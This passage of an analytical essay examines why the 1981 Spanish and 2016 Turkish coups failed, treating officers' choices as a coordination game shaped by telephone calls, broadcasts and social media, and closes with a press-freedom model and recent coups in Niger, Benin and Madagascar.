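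At about seven Armada offered to come and explain events to the king in person. Juste's question had made the palace suspicious, so the king told Armada to stay at army headquarters. The king and his staff spent the evening telephoning commanders. At about eight Milans told the king that he was at his command, but left the tanks where they were. Fernández Campo rang Tejero, who replied that he obeyed only Milans and hung up. With the cabinet held hostage, the king had the ministries' most senior remaining officials form a temporary government under Francisco Laína, the director of state security.

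Troops from the Brunete division had occupied the state broadcaster, which delayed any royal statement. One of the king's aides telephoned their colonel, who agreed to withdraw them, and they left some time after nine. A camera crew reached the palace at 11:35 and recorded the message shortly after midnight.

Meanwhile Armada had rung again. He warned of a massacre in Congress and a split in the army, and offered to "sacrifice" himself by becoming prime minister. Fernández Campo told him that if he went to Congress, he must go in a personal capacity and not use the king's name. Armada arrived around half past midnight and told Tejero that he would ask the deputies to accept a coalition, with two Socialists and two Communists in the cabinet. Tejero and his men would fly into exile. Tejero was furious. Milans urged him to accept, but Tejero ordered Armada out of the building.

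The king appeared on television at about 1:15 a.m. in the uniform of a captain general. He said that he had ordered the civil and military authorities to uphold the constitution, and that the Crown would not tolerate any attempt to interrupt democracy by force. Minutes later he sent Milans a written order to withdraw his units and tell Tejero to give up. Milans had pulled his troops back by about 4:30. Major Ricardo Pardo Zancada, who had driven to Congress with a column of military police to support Tejero, surrendered at nine, and Tejero followed soon afterwards. The deputies walked free around midday, almost eighteen hours after the assault. Milans, Armada and Tejero each received thirty years in prison.

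### What the officers wanted to know

Guillermo Quintana Lacaci, the captain general of Madrid, stopped his troops from joining the coup. He later told the defence minister that he did this because Franco had ordered him to obey the king, and the king had ordered him to stop the coup. If the king had told him to attack parliament, he said, "I would have done so."

An officer like that cared more about what the king wanted than about who was winning, so all three chief plotters claimed to speak for the king, and they were believable. Armada had worked beside him for years and still talked to him often. Three weeks before the coup he became the army's deputy chief of staff in Madrid, at the king's request and against Suárez's wishes.

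Juste's question shows how an officer could test the claim that the king was behind the rising. If he was, his old adviser Armada would probably be with him that evening. Armada's absence was evidence against Torres Rojas's story, and Juste learned of it from someone the plotters could not instruct. This also explains why Armada tried so hard to get into the palace, since an honest answer to the same question would have helped the coup once he was inside.

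### The telephone and the television

The king used a telephone call to address one general's doubts and get a promise from him. Antonio Elícegui, the captain general of Zaragoza, testified that the king rang him at about eight and said that others were using the king's name falsely. The king told him to take orders only from the joint chiefs of staff and to ring the palace if he doubted an order.

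But Elícegui did not learn from the call what the other captains general would do, and he kept trying to find out. Muñoz Bolaños, in *La V Región Militar durante el golpe de Estado del 23-F*, reconstructs Elícegui's evening from the trial records. The Brunete division had more than 100 tanks on exercise near Zaragoza. At 9:05, an hour after the king's call, some of the division's units there left their camp, and at about 9:30 they came back. Muñoz Bolaños suggests that they may have returned because no region except Valencia had made a similar move. Elícegui's testimony should be treated with some caution, since he had reason to make himself look loyal. He also said that the king first called him the next morning, on a military line, but the palace had no such line.

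Quintana Lacaci made notes that night on where each captain general stood. *El País* published them ten years later.

| Headquarters | Captain general | Position in Quintana Lacaci's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Madrid | Quintana Lacaci | Loyal to the king |
| Burgos | Polanco | Completely loyal |
| Granada | Delgado | Completely loyal |
| La Coruña | Fernández Posse | Law-abiding at heart, but would join if Burgos did |
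| Barcelona | Pascual Galmés | Law-abiding at heart, but would join if Zaragoza did |
| Canary Islands | González del Yerro | Doubtful, then loyal on learning of Milans's and Armada's roles |
| Seville | Merry Gordon | Waiting for the others before joining |
| Zaragoza | Elícegui | Kept ringing to ask what Madrid would do |
| Valladolid | Campano | Many doubts, and thought that "something" more should be done |
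| Balearic Islands | De la Torre | Waiting to see, and would join Milans |
| Valencia | Milans del Bosch | In revolt |

Only three of the eleven generals were unconditionally loyal. At least five others were watching their colleagues, as we would expect in a coordination game. Zaragoza was especially important. Taken literally, the notes imply that a rising there would have brought in Barcelona, and that a revolt on that scale might have brought in Seville, Valladolid and the Balearics. With Valencia, that would have made six of the eleven regions. But the notes are one man's impressions from telephone calls, and they don't show which generals had already spoken to the king.

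Twenty years later, Armada said Elícegui had told him that he would do nothing himself, but that it was shameful to leave Milans on his own. If Armada remembered this correctly, Elícegui wanted the coup to succeed but would not go first.

The broadcast reached people whom the calls could not, including colonels, conscripts and the public. It also let every commander know what the others had heard. The generals probably had some of this shared knowledge already. According to an unsigned account in the files that Spain released in 2026, the king sent all the captains general a message at 10:35 p.m. ordering them to maintain the constitutional order. If each could see that the others had received it, the eleven most important men in the army shared the same information almost three hours before the broadcast.

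Television also made the king's position hard to reverse. A general who heard it only by telephone could suspect that the king was waiting to see what happened, or was telling different people different things. Once the king had condemned the coup in front of the whole country, he could not easily accept a government that came out of it. He told Milans in the written order that "after this message" he could not turn back.

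By then, most of the military decisions had gone against the plotters. The Brunete division's main force had stood down early in the evening, its tanks near Zaragoza had returned to camp, and its men had left the broadcaster. Apart from the half-hour sortie in Zaragoza, ten of the eleven regions had kept their troops off the streets. The units still in revolt were Milans's troops, Tejero's guards and Pardo Zancada's column, which had slipped away from Juste by half past midnight.

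The broadcast therefore can't explain why the army failed to rise. It may explain why Milans gave up, because he kept his tanks out after speaking to the king privately but withdrew them in the hours after the message. But he had also just learned that Tejero had rejected Armada, which ended his political plan. The broadcast probably also stopped waverers from reconsidering during the night.

### What the 2026 documents add

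On 25 February 2026 the Spanish government published 153 documents about the coup. Artiles Garcia and Iniguez De Onzono (2026), in *Spain releases secret 1981 coup documents after 45 years*, report that these were about a quarter of those officials had located, although a government spokesperson had described them as all the documentation in the ministries. The release includes transcripts but no recordings, and the full court file remains closed.

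An unsigned document written after the coup lists what the plotters saw as their mistakes. The first was leaving "the Bourbon", meaning the king, free and treating him as a gentleman, according to Ara's *The documents from February 23rd support the official version of the coup* (2026). Another unsigned document, from November 1980, describes a harsher plan by a group linked to Tejero's earlier plot. Ara's *A group of coup plotters with ties to Tejero planned to kill* reports that under this plan the king's life would depend on "the acceptance of the fait accompli".

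The plotters could hardly have followed this plan in 1981, because their conspiracy depended on telling other officers that the king supported it. Guarding him at gunpoint would have shown that he didn't, so they left him free and able to use his telephones. Milans would probably not have agreed to the plan anyway.

The files also include an internal report by CESID, the military intelligence service, which found that six of its members had known of the coup in advance or planned support for it. They tried to hide this by inventing an operation to explain their movements that day, according to Spain in English's *Declassified documents in Spain lift shadow over former king Juan Carlos* (2026). Courts convicted only one of the six, Captain Vicente Gómez Iglesias, and acquitted his superior, Major José Luis Cortina. CESID dismissed the other four, but they never stood trial.

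Telephone taps recorded Tejero's wife on the night of the coup. She and her daughter said he had told them that the king and all the captains general were behind it, according to Catalan News' *Declassified documents reveal that 6 intelligence agents were involved in 1981 coup*. She complained that the others had deceived him and left him lying there "like a cigarette butt". Her calls are good evidence of what Tejero believed, or at least of what he told his family, but they don't show that the king and the captains general actually supported the coup.

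The release contains no transcript of the king's calls to the eleven captains general. In his recent memoirs he wrote that he had rung them all, and that half favoured joining the coup but were unwilling to go against him. Nothing in the 153 documents confirms this, but Quintana Lacaci's notes give it some independent support. They show five of the eleven on the coup's side or close to it, with Milans in revolt and four others leaning his way. The notes are better evidence of the generals' sympathies than of why they held back. Ara's *What do the 23-F papers leave unresolved?* (2026) lists other gaps, including the calls that the hostage-takers made from Congress. Laína had ordered the telephone company to intercept them, but the released files contain no trace of the recordings.

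### Was the king involved?

The suspicion has several sources. The king had lost patience with Suárez, and Armada knew it. In October 1980 Armada sent the palace a plan for a coalition under a neutral figure, possibly a general, and Fernández Campo later confirmed that Armada himself was the intended leader. The king then asked for Armada's transfer to Madrid. Pinilla García suggests that the king may have wanted to help Armada become prime minister, or may have decided against the idea and been consoling him, but finds no evidence that settles the question.

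Some of the king's conduct during the coup also invites criticism. According to Muñoz Bolaños, he at first favoured a statement in which the joint chiefs would take power, until Fernández Campo explained that it would make the army look like the country's master. The palace let Armada go to Congress although it already suspected him. Some critics take the king's late broadcast as evidence that he was waiting to see who would win, and at the trial the plotters' side interpreted his words about not turning back the same way. In February 1982 CESID noted suspicions that, to protect the Crown, he had secretly met some of the main plotters before their trial.

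Charles Powell's main reply is that the king could easily have made the coup succeed. The captains general offered him their obedience when he called, so he only had to tell them to join. The king refused to have Armada at the palace at about seven, when the coup could still have gone either way. Soldiers at the broadcaster and the camera crew's late arrival explain most of the delay in his televised message. He recorded it before anyone at the palace knew how Armada's visit to Congress had ended. Nobody has substantiated the claim that he recorded a second version in case the coup succeeded.

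This is a strong argument against the claim that the king wanted Tejero's assault to succeed. It is a weaker argument against the claim that he had earlier favored a coalition under Armada and drew back when he heard shooting in parliament. Muñoz Bolaños thinks that the king had "limited knowledge" of Armada's political scheme, and the plan sent to the palace supports that much. But knowing that a general hopes to become prime minister through a vote is very different from approving an armed attack on the deputies. Belda Pérez-Pedrero (2021), in *23 de febrero de 1981*, adds that the constitution barred the king from backing Armada's candidacy. Any encouragement would therefore have been unwise, but this doesn't prove that he gave it.

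The 2026 files mostly help the king's case, since they show plotters blaming him for their failure and record his order to keep Armada away. But too many conversations are missing for the files to clear him completely. Ara notes that another newspaper, *El Punt Avui*, concluded that they left his role unclear. On the present evidence, he probably did not know about the assault beforehand, and he opposed it within an hour or so after it began. He may also have complained about Suárez so freely that Armada could pass off his own plan as the king's.

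### Loyalty, rivalry and bungling

Loyalty to the king explains the outcome in Madrid, where Quintana Lacaci would have followed him whether he supported or opposed the coup. It probably influenced Juste too. It is a weaker explanation for Zaragoza and Seville, where the captains general seem to have sympathised with Milans and watched what one another did. If the king's word had been enough for them, they would not have needed to ask what their colleagues were doing.

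Muñoz Bolaños argues that the coup failed because the army's leaders were divided, and that those who wanted to join held back to avoid fighting their fellow officers. Most of the captains general had taken part in the 1936 rising, in which just over half of army officers clearly supported the rebels. That coup only partly succeeded and started a three-year war in which nearly 600,000 people died. Generals who remembered this had a strong reason not to join unless almost everyone else did.

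His account is compatible with the one based on loyalty. The king's orders kept Madrid and the Brunete division out of the coup, and the rest of the army could see that the capital was quiet. Pinilla García likewise thinks that the other captains general held back partly because the division had not occupied Madrid. A few loyal commanders in key posts could therefore influence much less loyal officers, as the Japanese emperor's order had in 1936.

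Charles Powell puts more weight on the quarrel between Armada and Tejero, which he thinks doomed the coup. The quarrel came too late to explain why the regions had stayed quiet all evening, but it ended the plotters' last chance of a partial victory. If Tejero had let Armada speak, frightened deputies might have accepted him, and some hesitant generals would have had a government they could call legal. Rivalry also lost the plotters support elsewhere. González del Yerro in the Canaries asked why Armada should lead the government instead of another general. Quintana Lacaci thought González del Yerro meant himself.

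Pinilla García tries to capture these disagreements with a scoring method inspired by game theory. He records whether the hardliners, Armada and the constitutional parties each accept, reject or might negotiate on four matters, such as a coalition government or keeping the constitution. He then scores possible outcomes by how well they fit everyone's positions. Armada's plan scores highest, at about 10.3 out of 12, and he concludes that it was the most likely result. A government under Calvo-Sotelo scores 6.7, the lowest of the five outcomes he considers, yet Congress elected Calvo-Sotelo two days after the coup.

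The method counts "might negotiate" as agreement with anything, so it favours a plan like Armada's, which he had deliberately kept vague. He could promise the politicians a constitutional government and the hardliners a much tougher one only as long as neither group knew what he had told the other. Tejero withdrew his support when he saw the list of ministers. Plotters can recruit people with different aims by hiding the details, but they then risk losing those people when it is time to act.

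Poor execution made the plotters' problems worse. Armada had wanted a bloodless operation that he could present as a rescue of the constitution. Instead, Tejero's men fired into the ceiling and manhandled the deputy prime minister, an elderly general, while the king listened on the radio. The plotters also held the state broadcaster for part of the evening but did not use it to announce that they had won. An early announcement that the king had approved a new government might have persuaded the commanders in Zaragoza and Seville to join the coup before the palace could reach them. But the lie would have been risky, because the king could deny it.

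## Why did seizing state television fail in Turkey in 2016?

The plotters who seized Turkey's state broadcaster, TRT, wanted the country's top general to speak on it. He refused to join them, so a newsreader read an anonymous statement. Private channels stayed on air, and one of them showed the president calling for resistance. The most senior commanders had rejected the coup before the president appeared, so his call mattered more to the crowds, who helped the police defeat the troops already on the streets.

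Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and his Justice and Development Party (AKP) had dominated Turkish politics since 2002. The army had intervened successfully against four governments between 1960 and 1997. *Turkey* (Esen and Gumuscu, 2017) describes how the AKP then reduced the army's influence with help from the followers of Fethullah Gülen, a Muslim cleric living in the United States. Trials for alleged plotting sent many secular generals to jail, and other officers took their posts. Almost half of the brigadiers involved in the 2016 coup had reached that rank after 2013.

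By then the AKP and Gülen's movement had become enemies. The government accuses Gülen of ordering the coup, which he always denied. Esen and Gumuscu think that several pieces of evidence, including officers' confessions, appear to incriminate the movement. They also report Amnesty International's claim that detainees were beaten and tortured, which is a reason to be careful with the confessions.

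### The night of 15 July

The plotters lost the advantage of surprise before they began. According to a General Staff statement in the pro-government Yeni Şafak's *Turkey's military says it learned about coup attempt at 4 pm*, senior commanders met that afternoon after a warning from the intelligence agency. The Stockholm Center for Freedom, an exile outlet reputed to be close to Gülen's movement, reports that the intelligence chief and the chief of staff, General Hulusi Akar, talked until about 8:30 p.m. Neither warned Erdoğan or the prime minister.

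Lieutenant Colonel Ümit Gencer, who was assigned to take the plotters' declaration to TRT, testified that the coup was supposed to start at 3 a.m. A colonel called him between 8:30 and 9 p.m. and told him to go at once, according to the state-run Anadolu Agency's *Turkey coup plotter says attempt made ahead of schedule*. The Sofia Globe's *Turkey coup said to have started earlier than planned* (2016) attributes the earlier start to fears of a leak.

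Akar told prosecutors that Major General Mehmet Dişli came into his office at about 9 p.m., announced the coup and invited him to lead it. Akar said that when he refused, officers handcuffed him and tightened a strap around his neck. They flew him to Akıncı, the air base near Ankara that the plotters used as their headquarters. A base commander there offered to put him on the phone to Gülen, according to his testimony (Amsterdam, 2016, *Translated Testimony of Gen. Hulusi Akar*). Robert Amsterdam is a lawyer whom the Turkish government had hired to investigate Gülen's movement. Dişli denied pressuring Akar and said that he too had gone to Akıncı at gunpoint (Hürriyet Daily News, *I have never been a Gülen follower, says top suspect in coup*).

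In Istanbul, officers in the plot set up a WhatsApp group at 9:15. *Transcript of Turkey Coup Plotters WhatsApp Group* (trbrtc and hasavrat, 2016) contains their messages, which the investigative group Bellingcat matched with photographs, videos and news reports. At 9:45 a major reported that his men had stopped traffic onto the first Bosphorus bridge. An hour later the plotters held the entrances to Atatürk Airport and the offices of TRT Radio.

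Prime Minister Binali Yıldırım went on television at about 11 p.m. and called the events an uprising. By 11:25, Turkish channels were reporting a statement, apparently from the military, that it had taken power, according to The National's *Timeline of Turkey's failed coup*. Soldiers forced TRT newsreader Tijen Karaş to read the plotters' declaration on air shortly after midnight, at 12:05 a.m. according to Bellingcat and 12:13 according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Timeline of Turkey's failed coup attempt*.

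At 12:26 Erdoğan appeared by FaceTime on CNN Türk, a private news channel. He blamed a minority within the armed forces and told people to go to the squares and the airport. The state's religious directorate then told imams in more than 86,000 mosques to recite a prayer usually used to announce funerals, and most did so over their loudspeakers. Thousands of people went out to face the tanks in Istanbul and Ankara.

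General Ümit Dündar, who commanded the First Army in and around Istanbul, publicly rejected the coup at about 1 a.m. He said in a live television interview that the plotters were a small group and that the armed forces did not support them, according to Anadolu Agency's *Turkish army commanders decry coup attempt*. Middle East Eye reports that the head of the navy also rejected the coup.

The plotters responded with more force. An officer responsible for the Bosphorus bridges wrote that his side had shot twenty to thirty people on one of them. Aircraft bombed parliament at about 2:45 a.m. TRT resumed normal broadcasting at 3:00, and Erdoğan landed in Istanbul twenty minutes later. At almost the same moment, soldiers arrived by helicopter to take CNN Türk off the air, and police arrested them before dawn. About 50 soldiers surrendered on the first Bosphorus bridge at around 8 a.m., according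 to the pro-government Daily Sabah's *Chronology of the fizzled coup attempt in Turkey* (2016). Special forces freed Akar half an hour later, and fighting at Akıncı ended that evening.

### How many rebelled, and how many died

The General Staff, which had an interest in making the rebels look few, later counted 8,651 soldiers on the plotters' side, about 1.5 per cent of the armed forces. A colonel in the WhatsApp group, who had the opposite interest, claimed 20,000, including units from Thrace that never reached the city. Bellingcat lists four Istanbul formations with a combined paper strength of 23,000, but only part of each joined the coup.

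The plot looks much larger judging by the number of generals arrested. Police arrested 151 of the armed forces' 358 generals and admirals, or 42 per cent, although an arrest in the weeks after the coup is poor evidence that someone joined it. Most of the officers who did take part were brigadiers and colonels. If even half of the arrested generals were in the plot, it had many commanders but surprisingly few troops, which suggests that the commanders could not bring their units with them.

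Esen and Gumuscu count 240 dead on the government's side: 173 civilians, 62 police officers and 5 soldiers. The Stockholm Center for Freedom gives 253. According to Bianet, Dündar, by then acting chief of staff, announced the next morning that 104 plotters had died, but Yıldırım later said 36. The early official total of 265 reported by DW included the figure of 104. Singh told the radio programme On the Media that Turkey's earlier coups had been bloodless or nearly so, and that plotters use violence to make up for a weak position.

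### What the statement needed to prove

The declaration on TRT was made in the name of a "Peace at Home Council", named after a slogan of Atatürk, the republic's founder. It promised a new constitution and the rule of law, but a corps commander watching it in another city would have wanted to know whether the army's leaders were behind the coup. Obeying was safe and probably also his duty if they were, but otherwise the coup was a mutiny.

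According to Hürriyet Daily News' *How a live broadcast with Akar was canceled*, the plotters expected Akar to join them and address the country live on TRT. The broadcast would have shown every officer at once that the man at the top of the chain of command supported the coup. *Turkey's Failed Coup* concludes that all the army's units would probably have followed him. He refused, which left the plotters in control of the station without anyone suitable to put on air.

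A general who shows his face on television risks his life if the coup fails, so viewers infer that he expects it to succeed. The Turkish plotters took no such risk. They had a newsreader read an anonymous text, which lacked credibility because, as Singh argued in his interview, anyone able to point a gun at a newsreader could have broadcast it.

The absence of a well-known general from the broadcast was itself evidence about who was behind the coup. Suppose that a commander at first thinks it equally likely that the high command is or is not behind a coup. There is a 90 per cent chance that a well-known general will appear on television within a few hours if the high command is involved, but only a 5 per cent chance if it isn't. If no general has appeared by then, the commander should think it only about 10 per cent likely that the high command is involved. These numbers are invented, but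 they show how a broadcast can make plotters look weaker than silence would, by drawing attention to who is absent.

Besides using state television, the plotters sent orders to units from the General Staff's headquarters to make the coup look like an official operation. But a commander who doubted an order could call Akar, who was supposed to have approved it, and if Akar did not answer, he could try Dündar. In the WhatsApp messages, an officer reported that the commander of the 2nd Corps would not send his troops to Istanbul, even after hearing that the order came from the General Staff.

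News of Akar's capture also hurt the coup. A lieutenant colonel in Sakarya, a province east of Istanbul, complained that reports of the arrest were circulating online and unsettling his men, and asked whether anything could be done. His soldiers had presumably gone out thinking that Akar was in charge. His complaint is some of the best evidence from the night that expectations about the high command affected ordinary troops, because a plotter writing to colleagues had no reason to invent it.

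Anyone who changed channels could also see that the plotters did not control the country. They had declared that they had taken over, but CNN Türk and other private stations were still showing ministers, opposition politicians and crowds. Erdoğan then appeared on a phone screen, which made him look vulnerable but also showed that the plotters had failed to capture the man they most needed to remove. For about twenty minutes they had been able to claim that he was finished, but his appearance made that claim absurd.

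### Who chose before the president's call

The timing of each commander's decision shows how much the FaceTime call can explain. The WhatsApp messages have exact times only until 10:45 p.m., and the later ones are not in perfect order, so some of the times below are inferences from events the officers mention. "Before" and "after" refer to the call at 12:26 a.m.

| Who | What they did | When |
|---|---|---|
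| Akar, chief of staff | Refused to lead the coup | Before, about 9 p.m. |
| Parts of the 6th Regiment, 2nd Armoured Brigade and 66th Mechanised Brigade | Went out for the plotters | Before, from about 9:30 p.m. |
| Deputies of Istanbul's police chief | Mostly complied, according to the plotters | Before, by 10:06 p.m. |
| Dündar, First Army commander | Kept ringing an officer in the plot, then approached a blocked bridge and turned back | Before, 10:17 to 10:42 p.m. |
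| Commander of the 66th Brigade | Rang one of the plotters "non-stop", and later told his units to withdraw | Calls before, at 10:19 p.m.; order uncertain |
| Sakarya's police chief | Refused to recognise the plotters | Probably before |
| Sakarya's gendarmerie | Said it had no men to spare; a superior then told it to ignore the plotters | Uncertain |
| 2nd Corps commander | Refused to send troops to Istanbul | Probably after, about 1 a.m. |
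| Aegean Army headquarters | Told units not to move without its orders | Probably after, about 1 a.m. |
| 5th Corps command | Refused reinforcements and gathered about 100 men, probably to use against the coup | Probably after |
| A battalion from Lüleburgaz, in Thrace | Set out to help the plotters, but police stopped it | Probably after |

The most important refusals came before the call. Akar turned the plotters down more than three hours earlier, and Dündar was trying to regain control of his army by a quarter past ten. The plotters knew how much Dündar mattered. They repeatedly asked one another whether anyone had captured him, and one officer tried to lure him to a military school by pretending to need help with a disobedient subordinate.

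The refusals by the corps commanders are harder to interpret. They came after Erdoğan's appearance and at about the time of Dündar's public statement, so either could have influenced them. But Dündar was also the commanders' direct superior, since their corps belonged to the First Army. If he rang them during the evening, as he rang others, they may have decided before they saw the president. The battalion from Lüleburgaz set out for the plotters anyway, so the call did not persuade everyone.

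Most of the army left no record of any decision. Hundreds of units stayed in their barracks, and their commanders may have been loyal, asleep or waiting to see who would win. After the coup failed, all of them had good reason to say they had been loyal from the start.

The police did change their behaviour. At 9:57 p.m. officers at the second bridge were following the plotters' orders, and at 10:44 those at the airport were cooperating. By the early hours of the morning the police were blocking roads, surrounding rebel troops and arresting them. Some had probably obeyed earlier only because soldiers were pointing rifles at them, but many may have thought that the whole army had taken over. The change fits the coordination account well, because their opinion of Erdoğan is unlikely to have changed in three hours. It also happened gradually, alongside the prime minister's statement, the president's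 call and orders from their own chiefs, so nobody can attribute it to one broadcast.

### Generals, police, crowds or bad planning?

Esen and Gumuscu credit the coup's defeat mainly to civilians. They argue that the plotters failed to control the media and then lost momentum when people filled the streets, which may have led cautious officers to stay out. The AKP had about 10 million members and its own system for contacting them. In Mamak, a district of Ankara, local officials reached 105,000 members within half an hour by text message and social media. Thousands of people then blocked the gate of the army base, and its tanks never got out. AKP-run towns parked lorries and diggers across roads and in front of barracks, with 6,000 vehicles used in Istanbul.

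Many of these people went out before Erdoğan called on them to. Bellingcat found video of crowds in the streets at 12:19, seven minutes before his call. In a survey taken in Istanbul eleven days later, 83 per cent of those who said they had gone out before the call had voted for the AKP, and 57 per cent were party members. Among those who said they had gone out afterwards, 90 per cent had voted for the AKP. The call seems to have enlarged the crowds without attracting a wider range of people.

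Crowds overpowered some of the soldiers, according to the plotters' own messages. In Sakarya, people overran the governor's office and handed the soldiers there to the police. The lieutenant colonel in charge wrote that if his men opened fire they would hit "3 or 5" people but could not stop the rest. Elsewhere, officers ordered their men to shoot, and several reported that crowds scattered under fire. Determined soldiers could therefore drive civilians off, but the plotters had too few such soldiers, and some gave up their weapons rather than shoot.

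The crowds might have achieved much less without the police. Police vehicles surrounded the troops in Taksim Square, and a police barricade stopped the battalion from Lüleburgaz. Sixty-two police officers but only five soldiers died on the government's side, so loyal army units seem to have done little of the fighting. Most of the army stayed where it was, which helped the government.

*Turkey's Failed Coup* gives the refusal of most senior generals as the first reason the coup failed, and says it partly decided the outcome in advance. Esen and Gumuscu accept that the coup was weaker from the outset because middle-ranking officers led it, and that nobody can know how it would have gone under more senior men. Earlier coups support this view. According to The Sofia Globe, two of Turkey's previous coups had the backing of the military's top leaders, including the chief of the General Staff.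 Albrecht and colleagues find that coups by officers outside the political elite usually fail, which also suggests that the plotters had poor odds once Akar refused.

Bad planning made things worse. Officers were still exchanging phone numbers while the coup was under way, and reinforcements arrived at one barracks to find their contact missing. The plotters closed the bridges, which created traffic jams that trapped their own columns. Starting early, at ten on a Friday evening in July rather than at 3 a.m., did particular harm because the streets were already full. At 3 a.m. most people would have been in bed, and far fewer would have seen the president on television or answered a text message from the party.

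These explanations are compatible. The generals' refusal kept the coup small by giving other commanders good reason not to join. The police and the crowds then defeated the few thousand soldiers who were already out. If the whole army had joined and Akar had backed the coup on television, the crowds would have had a much harder task and might not have gathered at all.

Plotters also phoned two opposition parties from the chief of staff's office to say that the coup was following the chain of command, but all three opposition parties in parliament condemned it. Their leaders had strong political reasons to want Erdoğan gone, so their statements were more convincing than the government's to an officer who hoped that secular Turks would welcome the army, as many had in the past.

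### Can plotters still control the news?

Singh's interpretation of Turkey follows from his theory. To make their victory look certain, plotters must also shut down the stations they don't intend to use, and the Turkish plotters left CNN Türk on air until after Erdoğan had used it. On this account the failure came from doing the broadcast badly, and says little against the idea that broadcasts matter. (Singh also said in the interview that the king's broadcast defeated the Spanish coup of 1981, which gives it more credit than the timing of that night allows.)

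The plotters had seized one state broadcaster in a country with dozens of stations, and they wanted the private channels off the air too. Around midnight a colonel wrote that these channels must be silenced. Others suggested attacking them from the air, shooting at the aerials on Çamlıca hill or cutting the lines to them. Late in the night officers were still writing that the media were "continuing".

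A more basic objection is that no plotter can now do what Singh recommends. In 1967 a few soldiers in Accra could take over the only station that mattered. Turkey in 2016 had cable, satellite, private news channels, text messages and Twitter, and Singh himself said that the old monopoly was gone. Tucker (2016), in *Tweeting Turkey, or how social media may have fundamentally changed the future*, argues that this could change coups altogether. He borrows Timur Kuran's idea that people differ in how many others must act before they join.

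Early information can determine how far a coup spreads. Suppose that 10 of an army's 100 units begin a coup, 20 more will join once they see 10 out, and another 30 will join once they see 30. The coup grows to 60 units. But if phone videos show only 8 of the first 10 leaving their barracks, the next group stays at home, and so does the group after it. Before phone videos, plotters could have announced that everyone was with them and hidden the absence of the other two units for a few hours.

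Tucker predicts that more coup attempts will fail, that successful ones will need to involve more people in advance, and that there will be fewer attempts as plotters realise this. He expects these effects to grow with the use of social media. He adds that the remaining attempts may be more likely to succeed, because only strong plots will go ahead. The run of coups in Africa since 2020 counts against the prediction of fewer attempts. However, Tucker allowed for different results where governments are unelected or have little public support, and there might have been even more coups without smartphones.

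Singh was less sure about social media and said that "the jury's still out". A message on Twitter can reach millions of people quickly, but each person reads it privately and can't be certain what others have seen. A national broadcast creates common knowledge, which matters most in the model of the 100 units. The distinction is less sharp than it was, since readers who see that a post has ten million views know that many others have seen it too.

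Events in Turkey support him on this point. Half a million tweets with anti-coup hashtags appeared between midnight and 4 a.m., and they helped people find out where the soldiers were. But Erdoğan's phone call reached the country because a television presenter held the phone up to a studio camera. The mosques provided an even older kind of public signal. Everyone in a neighbourhood could hear their loudspeakers and knew that the neighbours could too. The plotters lost their monopoly on public communication mainly because of private television and the mosques.

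CNN Türk also belonged to a media group that the AKP had often attacked, so viewers who distrusted official news had less reason to suspect a trick than if Erdoğan had appeared on a government channel. Esen and Gumuscu think that the channel's decision to give him airtime made his secular opponents much less likely to support the coup.

### How a freer press can protect a ruler

Erdoğan had spent years pressuring the kind of channel that helped save him. *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup*, by Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin, argues that rulers sometimes have a selfish reason to leave such channels alone. The paper lists Turkey, Venezuela in 2002 and the Soviet Union in 1991 among the cases where mass protest reversed a coup, and contrasts them with the removal of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, which the Soviet public heard about only when it was over.

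In the model, a ruler is either good or bad, and citizens don't know which. The ruler first decides how free the press will be. Citizens can learn the truth about him from the press only if it is free. An officer then decides whether to attempt a coup. Citizens can protest to bring the ruler back if the officer attempts one, or to remove the ruler if he doesn't. Protesters give something up by taking part, and they succeed only if there are enough of them, so citizens play a coordination game of their own.

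Let p be the citizens' estimate of the chance that the ruler is bad. Let λ (lambda) be the chance that they would restore a ruler whom they knew to be good. Let γ (gamma) be the value to the officer of keeping his present post, as a share of what a successful coup would bring him. When the press reports nothing, the officer attacks if

p > 1/2 − (1 − γ)/(2λ).

With λ at 0.5 and γ at 0.8, the officer attacks when p is above 0.3. If p is 0.4, citizens think the ruler is probably good, but they aren't confident enough to take many risks for him. The officer attacks, and protest restores the ruler only 10 per cent of the time. If a free press reports that the ruler is good, he is safe because the officer expects too much resistance, but if it reports that he is bad, he falls. The ruler doesn't know beforehand what the press will find, but his chance of survival rises from 10 to 60 per cent.

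If the officer were no threat, the same ruler should censor everything. At a p of 0.4, uninformed citizens would never rise against him, but a free press would cut his chance of survival to 80 per cent. A popular ruler, with a p of 0.2, has no use for a free press either, because the officer already fears the public too much to attack and honest reporting could only make an attack more likely. A free press therefore helps rulers who are threatened by their own officers and have lukewarm public support.

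A ruler does best when he can censor selectively. In the example, he should let all good news through and suppress bad news about two times in three. The public then still believes good reports enough to deter the officer, and the ruler's chance of survival reaches about 86 per cent. Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin also consider an officer who knows more about the ruler than the public does. A coup then suggests to the public that the ruler is bad, because officers are keener to remove bad rulers, and he needs a freer press to counteract that impression.

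Turkey fits the model's conclusion better than it fits the mechanism. In the model, the press protects a ruler by telling citizens what he is like. But Turks had known Erdoğan for more than a decade, and the people who defended him were mostly his own voters. They learned from television that night that he was alive, free and asking for help. A partly independent press could tell them this convincingly, but so could a loyal private channel that the plotters had forgotten to close.

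Erdoğan's conduct after the coup attempt is consistent with the theory. According to the model, a ruler who has dealt with the threat from his officers no longer gains anything from a free press. Erdoğan's government closed scores of newspapers and broadcasters while it purged the armed forces. But governments often close critical newspapers when they get the chance, so the closures can be explained without the model.

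### Signals in later coups

In July 2023, Niger's plotters avoided the Turkish plotters' mistake. After the Presidential Guard had detained President Mohamed Bazoum, Colonel-Major Amadou Abdramane announced on state television that the armed forces had removed him. Nine other uniformed officers appeared with Abdramane, so viewers could see who was taking the risk. Earlier that day, the presidency had said the army was ready to attack the guards. The next day, the army command backed the coup instead, saying it wanted to avoid deadly fighting between the forces.

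By its own account, the command joined the coup only to avoid a battle inside the army. It may also have sympathised with the plotters and preferred not to say so. Bazoum could still post online that the country's hard-won gains would be safeguarded, but the guards were holding him prisoner, so his message could not do what Erdoğan's call had done. Plotters who show their faces can also fail. Soldiers in Benin named their leader on state television in December 2025 and lost within a day.

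In Madagascar, soldiers sent the signal that mattered without using a television station. Young people had been protesting against power and water cuts for more than two weeks. On 11 October 2025, soldiers of an army unit called CAPSAT published a video urging the security forces to refuse orders to shoot, then drove into the centre of the capital with the protesters. The next day CAPSAT installed a new army chief, and officers of the gendarmerie also broke with the government. President Andry Rajoelina left the country, and on 14 October a CAPSAT colonel, Michael Randrianirina, announced that the military was taking power.

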